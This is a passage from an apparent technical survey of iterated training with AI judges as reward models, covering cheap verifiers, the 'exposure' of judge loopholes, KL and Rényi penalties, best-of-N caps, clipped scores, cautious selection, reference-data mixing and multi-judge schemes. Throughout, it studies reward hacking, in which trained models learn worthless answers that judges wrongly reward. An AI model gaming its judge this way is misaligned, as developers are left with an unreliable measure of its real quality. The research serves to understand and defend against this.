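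In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary judges with their natural errors. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. A judge decided which criteria on a list each answer met, and the weighted total was the reward. Three frontier models scored the trained models as gold judges.

Models trained with a cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each setting and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Choosing the cheapest judge that met an accuracy threshold lowered scores by 2.7 points on average and by 6.2 in the worst reported case. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse.

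A judge's agreement with the gold judges only roughly predicted how well the model it trained would score. GPT-oss 20B agreed with the gold judges more than Grok 4.20 did, but the model it trained scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the model trained by Grok 4.20. Some judges made models worse, and the weakest left a 1.7-billion-parameter model scoring well below its untrained level. The gold judges are also language models, and any bias they share with the judges used in training would make the training look more successful than it was.

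### Predicting which weakness training will find

A judge may have many weaknesses that a given model never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 known types of worthless answer that some judges accept as correct. They propose a measure called exposure:

exposure = how often the starting model writes such answers × how often the judge accepts them.

The expected number of undeserved rewards for a type of flawed answer is its share of the answers, times the rate at which the judge passes it, times the number of answers per training step. With 256 answers per step, a type that makes up 4% of the answers and passes half the time gets about five rewards per step. A type that makes up 0.3% and passes 90% of the time gets fewer than one, although the judge is worse at catching it.

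The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 300 steps in each of 36 runs, with seven judges and a hidden answer checker. The model took up one of the worthless types in 12 runs. In all 12, the first type it took up was the one with the highest exposure, while the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that type in only six.

All 12 runs used problems that the model could rarely solve. On such problems, the worthless answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, and GRPO then gives it more weight. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer has a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). This is about 1.9 when q is 20%, roughly the rate on hard problems, and 0.7 when q is 64%, roughly the rate on easy ones. Zhou's result is consistent with this, since the gap was large only when the model usually failed.

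Blocking a weakness with a fixed rule gained little time. In two runs, the researchers blocked the type that had taken over first, and another type took over only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In some runs, a second type displaced the first because the judge accepted it even more often. Exposure at the start doesn't predict these later changes, so a developer running several rounds would need to measure it again before each round.

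The main limitation is that the researchers had to plant the worthless answers by fine-tuning the model on them. The original model wrote only 19 such answers in about 175,000. The study therefore predicts which weakness a model finds first once it already produces several, but not how it comes to produce them.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between random and systematic error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by varying how often its judges wrongly accepted answers that had a certain feature. For one feature, training collapsed when the judge accepted these answers every time. When the judge accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% it was almost as good as with a perfect judge.

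The findings of Lyu and colleagues suggest why. A type of answer spreads only while the judge accepts it more often than the model's other answers. If a worthless answer passes half the time, honest attempts do better once more than half of them are right, but if it always passes, they can never do better.

Whether an error recurs also matters, but less than the earlier calculations might suggest. The programming study redrew its noise at every encounter, and the study states that this doesn't model persistent blind spots. That fits the earlier proof that redrawn, independent error cannot lower expected true value. But the arbitrary grader of Yue and Vance made fully persistent errors, and these did not spread to new questions either. To spread, an error has to persist and also follow a pattern that the model can recognise in the question or reproduce in its answers. A loop that reuses the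 same prompts in every round is an exception, because memorised errors also come back.

Error rates alone cannot explain the results. In the medical tests, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the gold judges about equally well, at 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet training with Gemma gave some of the best results, while training with Qwen3 8B made the model worse than it was before training. One possible reason is that the Qwen judge was grading a copy of itself, but the study did not test this.

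The length of a run explains some of the difference. Lyu and colleagues found that the time to the first takeover was inversely proportional to exposure. In their 36 main runs, no type that started below about two undeserved rewards per step took over within 300 steps. If the same relation holds for rarer weaknesses, one with a tenth of that exposure would need about ten times as many steps to take over first. A loop could run for that many steps, but a single run would not. The threshold applies only to first takeovers. In three additional runs, a type that started at 0.9 to 1.5 undeserved rewards per step had displaced the first one by step 300. Short runs aren't always safe either, since the gap in Zhou's study was close to its ceiling after two rounds.

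*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such studies, finds that errors a model can exploit lead to a plateau or collapse, random errors mostly delay learning, and systematic errors that the model cannot trigger stay bounded or do gradual damage. With a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, however, random errors also lower the final result, by an amount that depends strongly on the model.

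These distinctions make the two groups of studies compatible, but they do not show that a judge that passed a single run would be safe for ten rounds. Neither of the two studies by Plesner's groups repeated a whole round. Among the studies that did, Zhou used very few training problems, Ferbach and colleagues used images, and Wahi changed prompts instead of weights. Wolf and colleagues retrained their judge in every iteration, and the shared-adapter study took its rewards from unit tests, so neither tested an unchanged AI judge.

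None of the training studies in this section measured the tail of the judge's error before training, so the theory's implication that a heavy tail predicts a decline in later rounds is still untested on language models. A direct test would be to run the same training loop for several rounds with two judges that have equal average accuracy but different error tails, and check the outputs against an answer key after each round.

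## Limiting how hard each round selects

A developer who doubts a judge can still use it by limiting how much each round relies on it. The developer can penalise movement away from an earlier model, limit the number of outputs the judge chooses from, cap its scores, or use a selection rule that discounts the highest scores. Each limit helps with only some kinds of error, and a setting that is safe for one round can fail over ten rounds.

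### The KL penalty

RLHF maximizes the judge's average score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from a model called the anchor. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the anchor is often the supervised fine-tuned model, which has not yet been trained on the judge's scores. Kwa and colleagues proved four theorems about whether this penalty protects the true value.

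Theorem 1 covers any heavy-tailed distribution of scores. For any target average, however high, and any KL budget, however small, another distribution reaches the target within the budget. To construct it, pick a constant c and a high threshold s, and raise the total probability of all scores above s to c/s. These outputs each score more than s, so together they raise the average by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

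(c/s) · log(1 / P(U > s)).

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than s, so the cost goes to zero as s rises. The table shows the construction applied to the running example with Student-t error and c = 10. The average score is about 15 in every row.

| Threshold s | Share of outputs above s | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible rise in average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.21 | 1.56 |
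| 1,000 | 1% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.021 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0026 | 0.07 |

One round of best-of-4 uses 0.64 nats, almost four times the amount in the second row. With Laplace-distributed error, the same construction would need about 14 nats at any high threshold, and with normally distributed error the number of nats would grow in proportion to s.

The last column illustrates Theorem 2. If a quantity has a light tail under the base model, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. For a normally distributed true value with variance 1, the average can rise by at most √(2 · KL). In this construction the average hardly rises, because the outputs that score above 1,000 are barely better than the others.

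Theorem 3 extends the first theorem from distributions of scores to language models. A language model writes a text one token at a time, and the judge scores only the finished text. A model can therefore produce any reweighted distribution of finished texts by choosing each token with the probability that it follows the preceding tokens in those texts. So under heavy-tailed error, the training objective has no maximum, however strong the KL penalty is.

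By contrast, Theorem 4 states that the average true value of the optimal model grows without limit as β goes to zero if the true value V and the judge's error X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The optimal model multiplies each output's probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so the model favours good outputs as if the judge made no errors. In the running example with normal error, the average true value is 1/β.

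Kwa and colleagues count exponential tails as light, but Theorem 4 does not hold for Laplace error. In the running example, when β is 0.71 or lower, e^(X/β) has an infinite average, so no optimal model exists. As β approaches 0.71 from above, the average true value approaches 1.41, the same plateau as under best-of-N.

#### Would training find these models?

Kwa and colleagues doubt that training would usually find the models in Theorem 1, because these are only one family of high-scoring solutions and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow very large, and the true value might then grow too. The model also has to produce an extreme output before training can reinforce it, and in the example the base model writes an output that scores above 1,000 about once in 4.7 billion tries.

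The researchers are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget, which some developers enforce by adjusting β during the run. Suppose a model can change the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits the judge, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the average score is high, most of it comes from the exploits. To make them more extreme without exceeding the budget, the model has to reduce either quality or frequency, and reducing quality lowers the score less. The researchers think the true value would then probably end near its starting level.

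No comparable guarantee exists for error that depends on true value, even when the tails are light. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the model can move but does not correct the scores. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs work without a KL penalty. One of its examples used rule-based rewards, so that run is weak evidence about AI judges.

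#### A penalty on large changes in probability

KL divergence averages over the new model's outputs, so an enormous change to a very rare output can cost little. Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an order α above 1, puts more weight on such changes:

1/(α − 1) · log of the sum of P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α).

Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. The model in the table's second row is 0.17 nats from the base model in KL divergence but 13.1 nats in Rényi divergence of order 2.

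Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a limit on the Rényi divergence bounds the gain in the judge's score if the chance of a score above x falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), apart from constants, for some positive θ. This condition allows some heavy tails, but the tails of Student-t and Pareto errors fall too slowly. A simpler argument covers the Student-t error in the running example because the scores have a finite variance. If the Rényi divergence of order 2 is D, the average score can rise by at most the scores' standard deviation times √(e^D − 1).

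They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 1,500 steps against a small judge, with a stronger reward model as the gold judge. To give the scores heavy tails, they raised the size of each one to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. They used artificial tails because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiment tests the penalties under conditions that current judges may not produce.

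Raising scores to a power affects reinforcement learning but not best-of-N, because it preserves the order of the scores. Zhang and colleagues show that, for their class of tails, the average score under best-of-N grows only on the order of (log N)^(1/θ). Limiting the score's growth doesn't protect the true value, which still returns to its starting mean when the error is independent and heavy-tailed.

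### Which model the penalty refers to

In a loop, the developer can measure a model's distance from the base model or from the previous round's model. Each round of best-of-4 moves the model 0.64 nats from its predecessor. Over ten rounds these steps add up to 6.4 nats, but the final model is 12.9 nats from the base model.

The difference arises because KL divergence averages over the newer model's outputs. The first round's 0.64 nats is an average over the second model's outputs, many of which the judge ranks only moderately high. After ten rounds, nearly all outputs come from the very top of the ranking. The first round made those outputs about four times as likely, so for them it contributes log 4, or 1.39 nats. A developer who adds up the distances between successive models would therefore think the loop had moved the model half as far as it has.

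A penalty anchored to the previous model has the same problem. In the length example, the judge's score rises linearly with length, while true value falls past a certain length. With β = 1, the optimal model writes answers one standard deviation longer than the anchor's, which puts it 0.5 nats from the anchor. If the anchor moves each round, true value is 1.65 above its starting level after three rounds, 0.35 below it after seven and 5 below it after ten. The penalty in the tenth round is still only 0.5 nats, although the model is 50 nats from the base model.

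If the base model remains the anchor, true value stays 0.85 above its starting level for as long as the loop runs. Unless the developer improves the judge or deliberately lowers β, every round has the same optimal model, so rounds after the first change nothing. This bounds the drift, but it also prevents further gains when the judge's error is harmless. In the running example with normal error and β = 1, true value rises by 1 per round with a moving anchor, but by only 1 in total with a fixed anchor.

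*BOND* moves its anchor so that repeated small selections can go further than a single one. Yang and colleagues describe a version that updates the anchor with an exponential moving average, so the anchor moves only part of the way towards the current model each time. If the average applied to log-probabilities and the anchor moved 10% of the way each time, it would keep drifting, but at a tenth of the speed.

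Measuring the current model's distance from the base model takes little compute if the developer has kept a copy of the base. The developer samples outputs from the current model, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the differences. Restarting each model from the base, as Wolf and colleagues did, also prevents the starting point from drifting, but the penalty must still be for distance from the base model.

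### A cap on the number of draws and rounds

With best-of-N, the developer can limit the cumulative N directly. The audit described earlier gives the number of draws at which true value starts to fall, and the developer chooses N and the number of rounds, t, so that N^t stays below that number. If true value is still rising at the end of the pool, the pool size is the limit.

For example, in the competition mathematics test by Gui and colleagues, accuracy peaked at 64 draws when the reward model Tulu saw both question and answer. (The later drop was only 0.5 percentage points, too small to confirm.) A developer who treats 64 as the turning point can reach it in several ways:

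| Plan | Cumulative N | Outputs generated per training example |
|---|---|---|
| One round of best-of-64 | 64 | 64 |
| Two rounds of best-of-8 | 64 | 16 |
| Three rounds of best-of-4 | 64 | 12 |
| Six rounds of best-of-2 | 64 | 12 |

Under exact retraining, all four plans produce the same model. Smaller rounds need fewer outputs and give the developer more chances to stop. They also produce more intermediate models, each of which may learn to write something new.

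The turning point is only an estimate, so the developer should stop before reaching it. Under Gao and colleagues' best-of-N law, two rounds of best-of-4 would achieve 94% of the peak gain, and five rounds of best-of-2 would achieve 99%. The five-round plan has a cumulative N of 32, so the loop would not pass the true turning point even if it were half the estimate.

A developer who needs ten rounds would have to choose N = 1.5, because N = 2 would let an output become up to 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. One way to do this is to flip a coin for each training example to decide whether to keep the better of two outputs or a single unjudged one. No output can then become more than 1.5 times as likely in one round, or more than about 58 times as likely in ten.

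The cap helps when error is heavy-tailed, because it stops the loop near the peak. It also helps when error is wider on bad outputs, because it stops the loop before they dominate. When error is normal and independent, the cap only reduces improvement. In the running example, stopping at a cumulative N of 16 gives a true value of 1.25, compared with 3.45 after ten rounds of best-of-4.

Gui and colleagues tested caps on new prompts, but only within one round. A cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations of judge and task, compared with always choosing the best of 32. In the six combinations with a bad top, the gain was 9.2 points. A softer rule that chose at random but favored higher ranks did about as well.

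If later models learn to write things that the base model never wrote, the measured turning point no longer applies, and the developer needs a new audit of the current model's outputs.

### Clipped scores

Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. Like a bounded rating scale, it removes the failure in Theorem 1, because with a ceiling of 10, moving 1% of outputs to the top score raises the average by only about 0.1.

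Clipping does not change the order of outputs below the ceiling, so it affects best-of-N only by making the outputs above the ceiling tie. As with full marks on a rating scale, the loop ends with the base model's outputs from that tied group in their original proportions, so its final true value is the group's average.

A low ceiling on how hard each round selects can therefore keep a loop with heavy-tailed error from failing. The next table shows results for the running example after ten rounds of best-of-4, calculated from the composition rule.

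| Error | True value without clipping | True value with a ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.45 | 1.75 |
| Laplace | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| Student-t, three degrees of freedom | 0.06 | 1.33 |

Under Student-t error, the ceiling preserves about as much gain as the unclipped loop had at its peak in the third round, but under normal error it halves the gain. If the ceiling were 10 instead, the Student-t loop would settle at only about 0.31.

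Clipping also helps when scores are more spread out for wrong answers than for right ones. In the earlier example, the share of right answers fell below 2% after ten rounds. A ceiling of 2 would hold it at about 67%, while a ceiling of 5 would let it fall to about 15%. To choose a ceiling, the developer needs trusted labels for outputs that score above each candidate ceiling, but doesn't have to predict how many rounds the loop will run.

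Clipping the reward fails when the true value is heavy-tailed and the best outputs matter most. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system rewarded by profit. Clipping its reward to a fixed range removes any extra incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. In best-of-N selection, an output worth 50 would be no more likely to win than one worth 5 if both scored above the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues contrast the trading system with Atari games, where researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1, and suggest that clipping can be harmless when the reward is not the real goal.

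### Cautious selection

With cautious selection, a very high score no longer guarantees that an output is selected. The developer can sometimes select lower-scoring outputs, or lower the scores of outputs that are unusual for the judge.

#### HedgeTune

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how strongly to select when true value rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a one-time set of outputs with both judge scores and trusted scores. It converts the judge's scores to ranks between 0 and 1, then looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would no longer change the average true value.

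HedgeTune can set the number of draws in best-of-N or the parameter λ in soft best-of-N. Soft best-of-N picks an output with rank u with probability proportional to e^(λu). At the right λ, rank and true value are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. If the correlation is positive, stronger selection would help, and if it is negative, selection is too strong. HedgeTune can also tune Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of outputs and takes the best.

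In one test, the researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and true value in the top 5%. With the best λ, soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 draws onwards. They also trained judges with 44 million parameters on comparisons labelled by a gold judge, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. The tuned rules reached the peak and avoided the decline in cases where the gold score rose and then fell. If a judge always disagreed with the gold judge, the best setting was not to select.

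Under these selection rules, the true value can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues claim it has at most one whatever the true reward looks like. Suppose the bottom 80% of a judge's ranking is right half the time, the next 18% is right 90% of the time, the next 1.99% is always wrong, and the top 0.01% is always right. Accuracy is then 56% for a random pick, 70% for best-of-8, 3% for best-of-256 and almost 100% for best-of-1,000,000. The result of Gui and colleagues allows for this case, because it limits the number of turning points to the number in the judge's own curve. A developer should therefore look at the whole curve before trusting a single solution from HedgeTune.

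A selection strength λ tuned for one round is also too strong to use in each of several rounds. With many candidates per prompt and ranks fixed by the base model, t rounds at λ amount to one round at tλ. If HedgeTune gives λ = 6 for one round, a three-round loop should use about λ = 2 per round.

The same accumulation undoes the benefit of softer selection in general. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) shows that under normal error, the average error of the best-of-n winner is at most of order √(log n), while the average error under a randomised rule approaches a fixed limit as n grows. For weights of e^(U/2) in the running example, that limit is 0.5 in one round. But if each model reproduces the selected distribution, every further round adds 0.5. After ten rounds the average error is 5, compared with 3.45 for ordinary best-of-4, because the softer rule chooses among many more candidates.

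#### Best-of-Tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the rule separately for each prompt. They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and apply a version of the Hill estimator to the gaps between the highest scores and 1. The estimate κ then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant that the developer chooses. When κ is small, α is close to 1 and an output's weight grows exponentially with its score. When κ is large, α is close to 2 and the weight grows only linearly, so the top scores have less influence.

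The researchers tested three language models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with four judges and up to 1,024 draws. With best-of-N and exponential weights, accuracy typically rose and then fell. With a linear rule, accuracy did not fall, but it levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear rule and did not decline later. A test with a gold judge on general instructions gave a similar result.

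In this method, a "heavy tail" means that many outputs score close to the maximum, not that the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. A "light tail" means that very few outputs score that high. If a judge gives a few outputs absurdly high scores, its scores could therefore look light-tailed once the developer has scaled them, and the method would select aggressively when the top scores are least trustworthy.

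The estimate is also noisy with fewer than about 50 outputs per prompt, so it can't be used on the four outputs of a best-of-4 round. Linear weights also compound over rounds. If an output scoring 1 has twice the weight of an output scoring 0.5, ten rounds with many candidates increase its probability relative to the other's by a factor of about 1,000.

#### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, target extremal error. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary outputs. The predictor works well on outputs like those it has seen and worse on unusual ones, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an output is. The selection rule, which they call caution, picks the output with the highest value of

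judge's score − λ · prediction error.

Training the predictor requires prompts and outputs but no human labels. The researchers trained it only on answers that Llama 3.2 3B wrote to school mathematics problems, then used an open reward model to choose from up to 512 answers. The table shows accuracy at 512 draws.

| Task | Judge alone | Prediction error alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
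| Competition mathematics | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The cautious method, which subtracts a penalty from the judge's scores, did better than the judge alone on all three tasks. But on the two harder tasks, ignoring the judge and choosing the most familiar output worked even better. The judge's scores on those tasks were too misleading for the penalty to correct.

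Part of the gain may come from formatting. Familiar outputs tend to follow the required format, and an answer in the wrong format could count as wrong even when the reasoning is sound. In one of the researchers' examples, the judge gave a very high score to a wrong, long-winded answer that did not follow the format, and caution ranked it near the bottom. In another, from a different problem, caution ranked a short, correct answer in the right format first, although the judge had placed it near the bottom.

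The penalty doesn't help when the judge overrates ordinary-looking outputs, because those resemble the predictor's training data. It also doesn't reduce regressional error, which occurs even on outputs similar to the judge's own training data.

None of the three groups trained a new model on the outputs it selected, so all of these results are for a single round. Using caution over several rounds would require the developer to choose which model defines what is familiar, as with the KL penalty. If the developer keeps the predictor trained on the base model's outputs, the penalty keeps holding later models back, even from real improvements. If the developer retrains it each round, an overrated kind of output becomes familiar as soon as it has spread, and the penalty on it disappears.

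## Mixing in data the judge did not choose

Penalties, caps and clipped scores all weaken the judge's influence on each round. A developer can also keep the judge's choices unchanged and fill part of every training set with reference data, which the judge did not select. Each round then partly undoes the effect of the judge's errors from earlier rounds.

### A favoured phrase, with and without mixing

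Suppose 1% of the base model's outputs contain a flattering phrase that the judge wrongly favours, and each round of selection doubles the odds that an output contains it. Without reference data, ten rounds raise those odds from 1:99 to about 10:1, so 91% of outputs contain the phrase.

Now suppose half of each training set is reference data, 1% of which contains the phrase. In the first round, 1.98% of the judge's picks contain it, so the phrase appears in 1.49% of the whole training set. After ten rounds that share is only 5%, and it eventually levels off at 7.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other mixes.

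| Reference data in each training set | Share with the phrase after ten rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 100% |
| 10% | 67% | 80% |
| 25% | 33% | 51% |
| 50% | 5% | 7.3% |
| 75% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A small amount of reference data mostly delays the spread. While the phrase is rare, selection roughly doubles its share among the judge's picks. If the picks make up three quarters of the training set, the phrase's share still grows by a factor of about 1.5 per round. If they make up half, dilution by the reference data cancels the doubling, and only the few examples of the phrase in the reference data push its share up. A rare kind of output multiplies from round to round whenever the factor by which selection increases its share, times the judge-selected fraction of the training set, is above 1.

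### What Ferbach and colleagues guarantee

Ferbach and colleagues write the update with a mixing weight λ (unrelated to the tail rate λ used earlier):

next model = 1/(1+λ) · reference data + λ/(1+λ) · picks from the current model.

With λ = 1, half of the training set is reference data. As λ grows without limit, the update approaches the earlier loop, in which the judge selects all the training data.

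If nobody selects the outputs, mixing in real data can bring the model back to its best fit to that data. They prove this even for large shares of generated data, as long as the model starts nearby and can fit the real data closely enough. With selection, the model no longer returns there. If it starts at the reference distribution, then after every round the average of e^U exceeds the reference average by at least

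λ/(1+λ)³ · ((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^U) / e^(U_max),

where K is the number of candidates per choice and the variance is that of the reference data.

The formula gives a cautious lower limit. Suppose the judge scores half of the reference data 1 and the other half 0, and the developer uses the soft choice among four candidates with λ = 1. The formula guarantees that at least 51.5% of later outputs score 1, but the actual share is 59% after one round and levels off at about 65%. The guaranteed gain also shrinks to zero as λ grows, even though the loop reaches its highest scores without reference data, so a developer can't use the formula to choose λ.

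Their other guarantee limits how far the model can move. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), its KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

With four candidates, the condition requires more than 75% reference data. The bound is then 1.39 nats at 80% reference data and 0.41 nats at 90%, for any number of rounds.

The condition comes from applying the growth rule in the phrase example to the worst case. Selection among K candidates can make an output at most K times as likely, so if the judge's picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, no output's probability can keep multiplying from one generation to the next. With 80% reference data and four candidates, no output becomes more than four times as likely as in the reference data. An overrated answer that the base model writes once in 100,000 tries therefore stays below 4 in 100,000.

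Ferbach and colleagues also repeated their image experiment with λ = ½, so that two thirds of the training data were real photographs. The class shares, which had become unequal without real data, stayed roughly equal, while the classifier's score rose and then levelled off. The KL theorem covers λ = ½ only for choices between two candidates. The researchers kept only one generated image in twenty, so the theorem doesn't apply to this experiment, though mixing probably still helped.

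### A bounded distance is not an improvement

In the first guarantee, U is the judge's score. If the judge gives its highest scores to bad answers, the theorem guarantees more bad answers. The KL bound limits the damage but does not show that the true value rises.

Mixing in reference data guarantees a minimum level of true value. If half of each training set is reference data and half of the reference answers are right, at least a quarter of the next model's answers are right, however bad the judge's picks are. The guarantee requires true value to have a lower bound, since otherwise a few terrible outputs could outweigh the rest.

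With best-of-4 selection, long-run results depend heavily on the share of reference data. The next table gives these results for the running example and for the earlier judge whose scores vary more on wrong answers, where half the base model's answers are right. The figures are calculated from the composition rule, with base-model outputs as the reference data and exact retraining.

| Reference data | Gain in true value, normal error | Gain in true value, Student-t error | Right answers, judge noisier on wrong ones |
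|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | No limit | 0.04 | 28% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53% |

When 50% of the data is mixed in, each group of four candidates contains on average two that won an earlier selection, each against three others. Over the generations, some outputs have therefore beaten more and more base-model outputs. In the long run, about 46% of all outputs come from the very top of the judge's ranking, where its errors are largest. When 80% is mixed in, each group contains on average fewer than one earlier winner, so most chains of selection soon end, and the kind of error the judge makes hardly matters.

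Mixing makes the loop safer, but it holds back good outputs that the judge rates correctly along with bad ones that it overrates. In all three columns, an endless loop with 80% reference data does worse than a single round of best-of-4 without any (0.2 versus 0.73 under normal error). A developer who can count the rounds and stop in time would do better to stop, so mixing is more suitable when the loop has to keep running or nobody knows its turning point.

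Mixing in this data also restrains models that learn to write something new, such as the ever longer answers in the length example. Suppose half of each training set comes from the base model, and each new model's answers have the same average length as its training set. Average length then settles about one standard deviation above the base model's, and true value stays about 0.87 above its starting level.

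### When preferences follow the outputs

Fresh human labels can correct a judge only if people's preferences do not drift along with the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study this drift in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their setup, an output's score depends on how well its features match users' current preferences. After each round, those preferences move a small step towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

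Without reference data, this loop has many possible end states. For every kind of output, there is one in which the model writes nothing else and users' preferences match it exactly. If a kind starts with a large enough share, and preferences start close enough to it, the share of everything else shrinks towards zero. The starting point therefore decides which kind wins. (The theorem excludes kinds with identical features, because users can't tell them apart.)

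With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same end state from any starting point. Wei and colleagues give a formula for that end state when the number of candidates is large and preferences are fixed. The 7.3% in the phrase example comes from this formula.

Their proven threshold is far too strict to use in practice. It depends on how sharply users choose between outputs. At a sharpness of 1, the theorem requires about 99.7% reference data. At 5, the value in the main experiments, it allows about one user-selected output in ten billion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers acknowledge that its constants describe the worst case.

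In those experiments, an image generator went through 20 rounds. When all the training data were user-selected, planes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% if users initially preferred planes, and cats came to dominate if they initially preferred cats. When 90% of the data were reference data, the ten classes kept nearly equal shares with either initial preference.

Both results are weaker evidence than they look. Preferences moved only 1% of the way each round, so after 20 rounds the starting preference still made up about 82% of the current one, and fixed preferences would have produced much the same takeover. And if 90% of the training data contain ten classes in equal shares, exact retraining keeps every class between 9% and 19%, so the two runs could not have ended far apart.

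#### Choosing the reference data

A developer who knows which outputs are at risk can use less reference data. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four image classes to keep a share of at least 8%, and assigned those classes much higher collection costs than common classes.

| Reference data | Share of the training set | Cost per round | Shares of the four classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
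| Equal amounts of all classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% to 7.7% |
| Equal amounts of all classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
| Chosen for the four classes | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% to 11.3% |

The chosen mix met the target with about a third less reference data than the uniform mix. But the smallest mix that meets the target needs at most five of the ten classes, which can leave the other five with no reference data. The method protects only what the developer listed, so an unknown judge error may still displace something else.

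The reference data must also be free of earlier selection by a judge. Ferbach and colleagues point out that LAION-Aesthetics, a public image collection, includes generated images that a reward model had picked. Using such a collection as reference data would reintroduce some of a judge's preferences.

### When some choices work against people

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a loop in which some of the people choosing outputs want to steer the model away from what ordinary users prefer. They prove that the model still improves for ordinary users if the two groups' scores are positively correlated. If the scores are negatively correlated, this guarantee fails even with real data in the mix. The theorem then no longer rules out the model getting worse, though it does not prove that it will.

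In Wei and Zhang's experiments with small images, the attack changed a fifth of the preference labels. They then mixed real images with the generated ones in several proportions. The real images pulled the class shares back towards those of the real data, but not towards the classes that users preferred. They conclude that a limited amount of real data is not enough to defend against such attacks.

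They counted it as a failure that the model did not match users' preferences. Reference data can't produce that match because it contains no information about which outputs users like. It can only return the model to roughly where it started. An AI judge can cause the same problem without hostile intent if its scores are negatively correlated with true value among the outputs it compares, which can happen after several rounds of selection.

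### Selecting with several judges

Using two judges can also keep a model from collapsing onto one judge's favourite outputs, even without reference data. Falahati and colleagues let two judges take turns at random, with the first choosing a fraction q of the training examples. If the judges' favourite outputs differ enough, and no other output appeals to both, the model keeps producing both kinds, in proportions close to q and 1 − q.

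The long-run share of outputs that are the first judge's favourites stays within a range that depends on how much lower each judge scores the other's favourites. For q = ½, a gap of 3 points keeps that share between 47% and 53%. A gap of 1 point only guarantees a share between 21% and 79%, and a gap of half a point gives no guarantee.

When the judges' favourites lie close together, the model settles on a compromise instead. In a simulation with two-dimensional points, this happened when the favourites were about 2 units apart or less. A compromise can be an improvement. If one judge overrates long answers and the other overrates short ones, medium-length answers may be closer to what people want.

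The image experiments only partly support the theory. With two preferences in equal proportions, the generator still produced a mix of classes after 25 rounds. With a 30/70 split, the entropy of the classes (a measure of their variety) fell to 0.04 nats, although two classes in those proportions would give 0.61. The less frequent preference had almost disappeared, which the theory doesn't predict for judges whose favourites differ enough. Image quality also improved with more preferences, but each preference favoured a different class, so the setup almost guaranteed that adding preferences would bring back missing classes.

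Falahati and colleagues also retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 30 rounds, using one judge for helpfulness and another for safety. Using either judge alone improved that judge's score but worsened the other's. Alternating between them kept both scores competitive and preserved more variety in wording. The same judges selected the outputs and measured the result, so the run doesn't show whether people would have preferred the outputs.

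Alternating between two judges does not remove an error that only one of them makes. If the second judge's favourites are worthless, about half of the outputs can still end up worthless. An error that both judges share is worse, because the outputs it favours become more common whichever judge is choosing. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that training can also end at outputs that several judges support, a case their two-judge result excludes.

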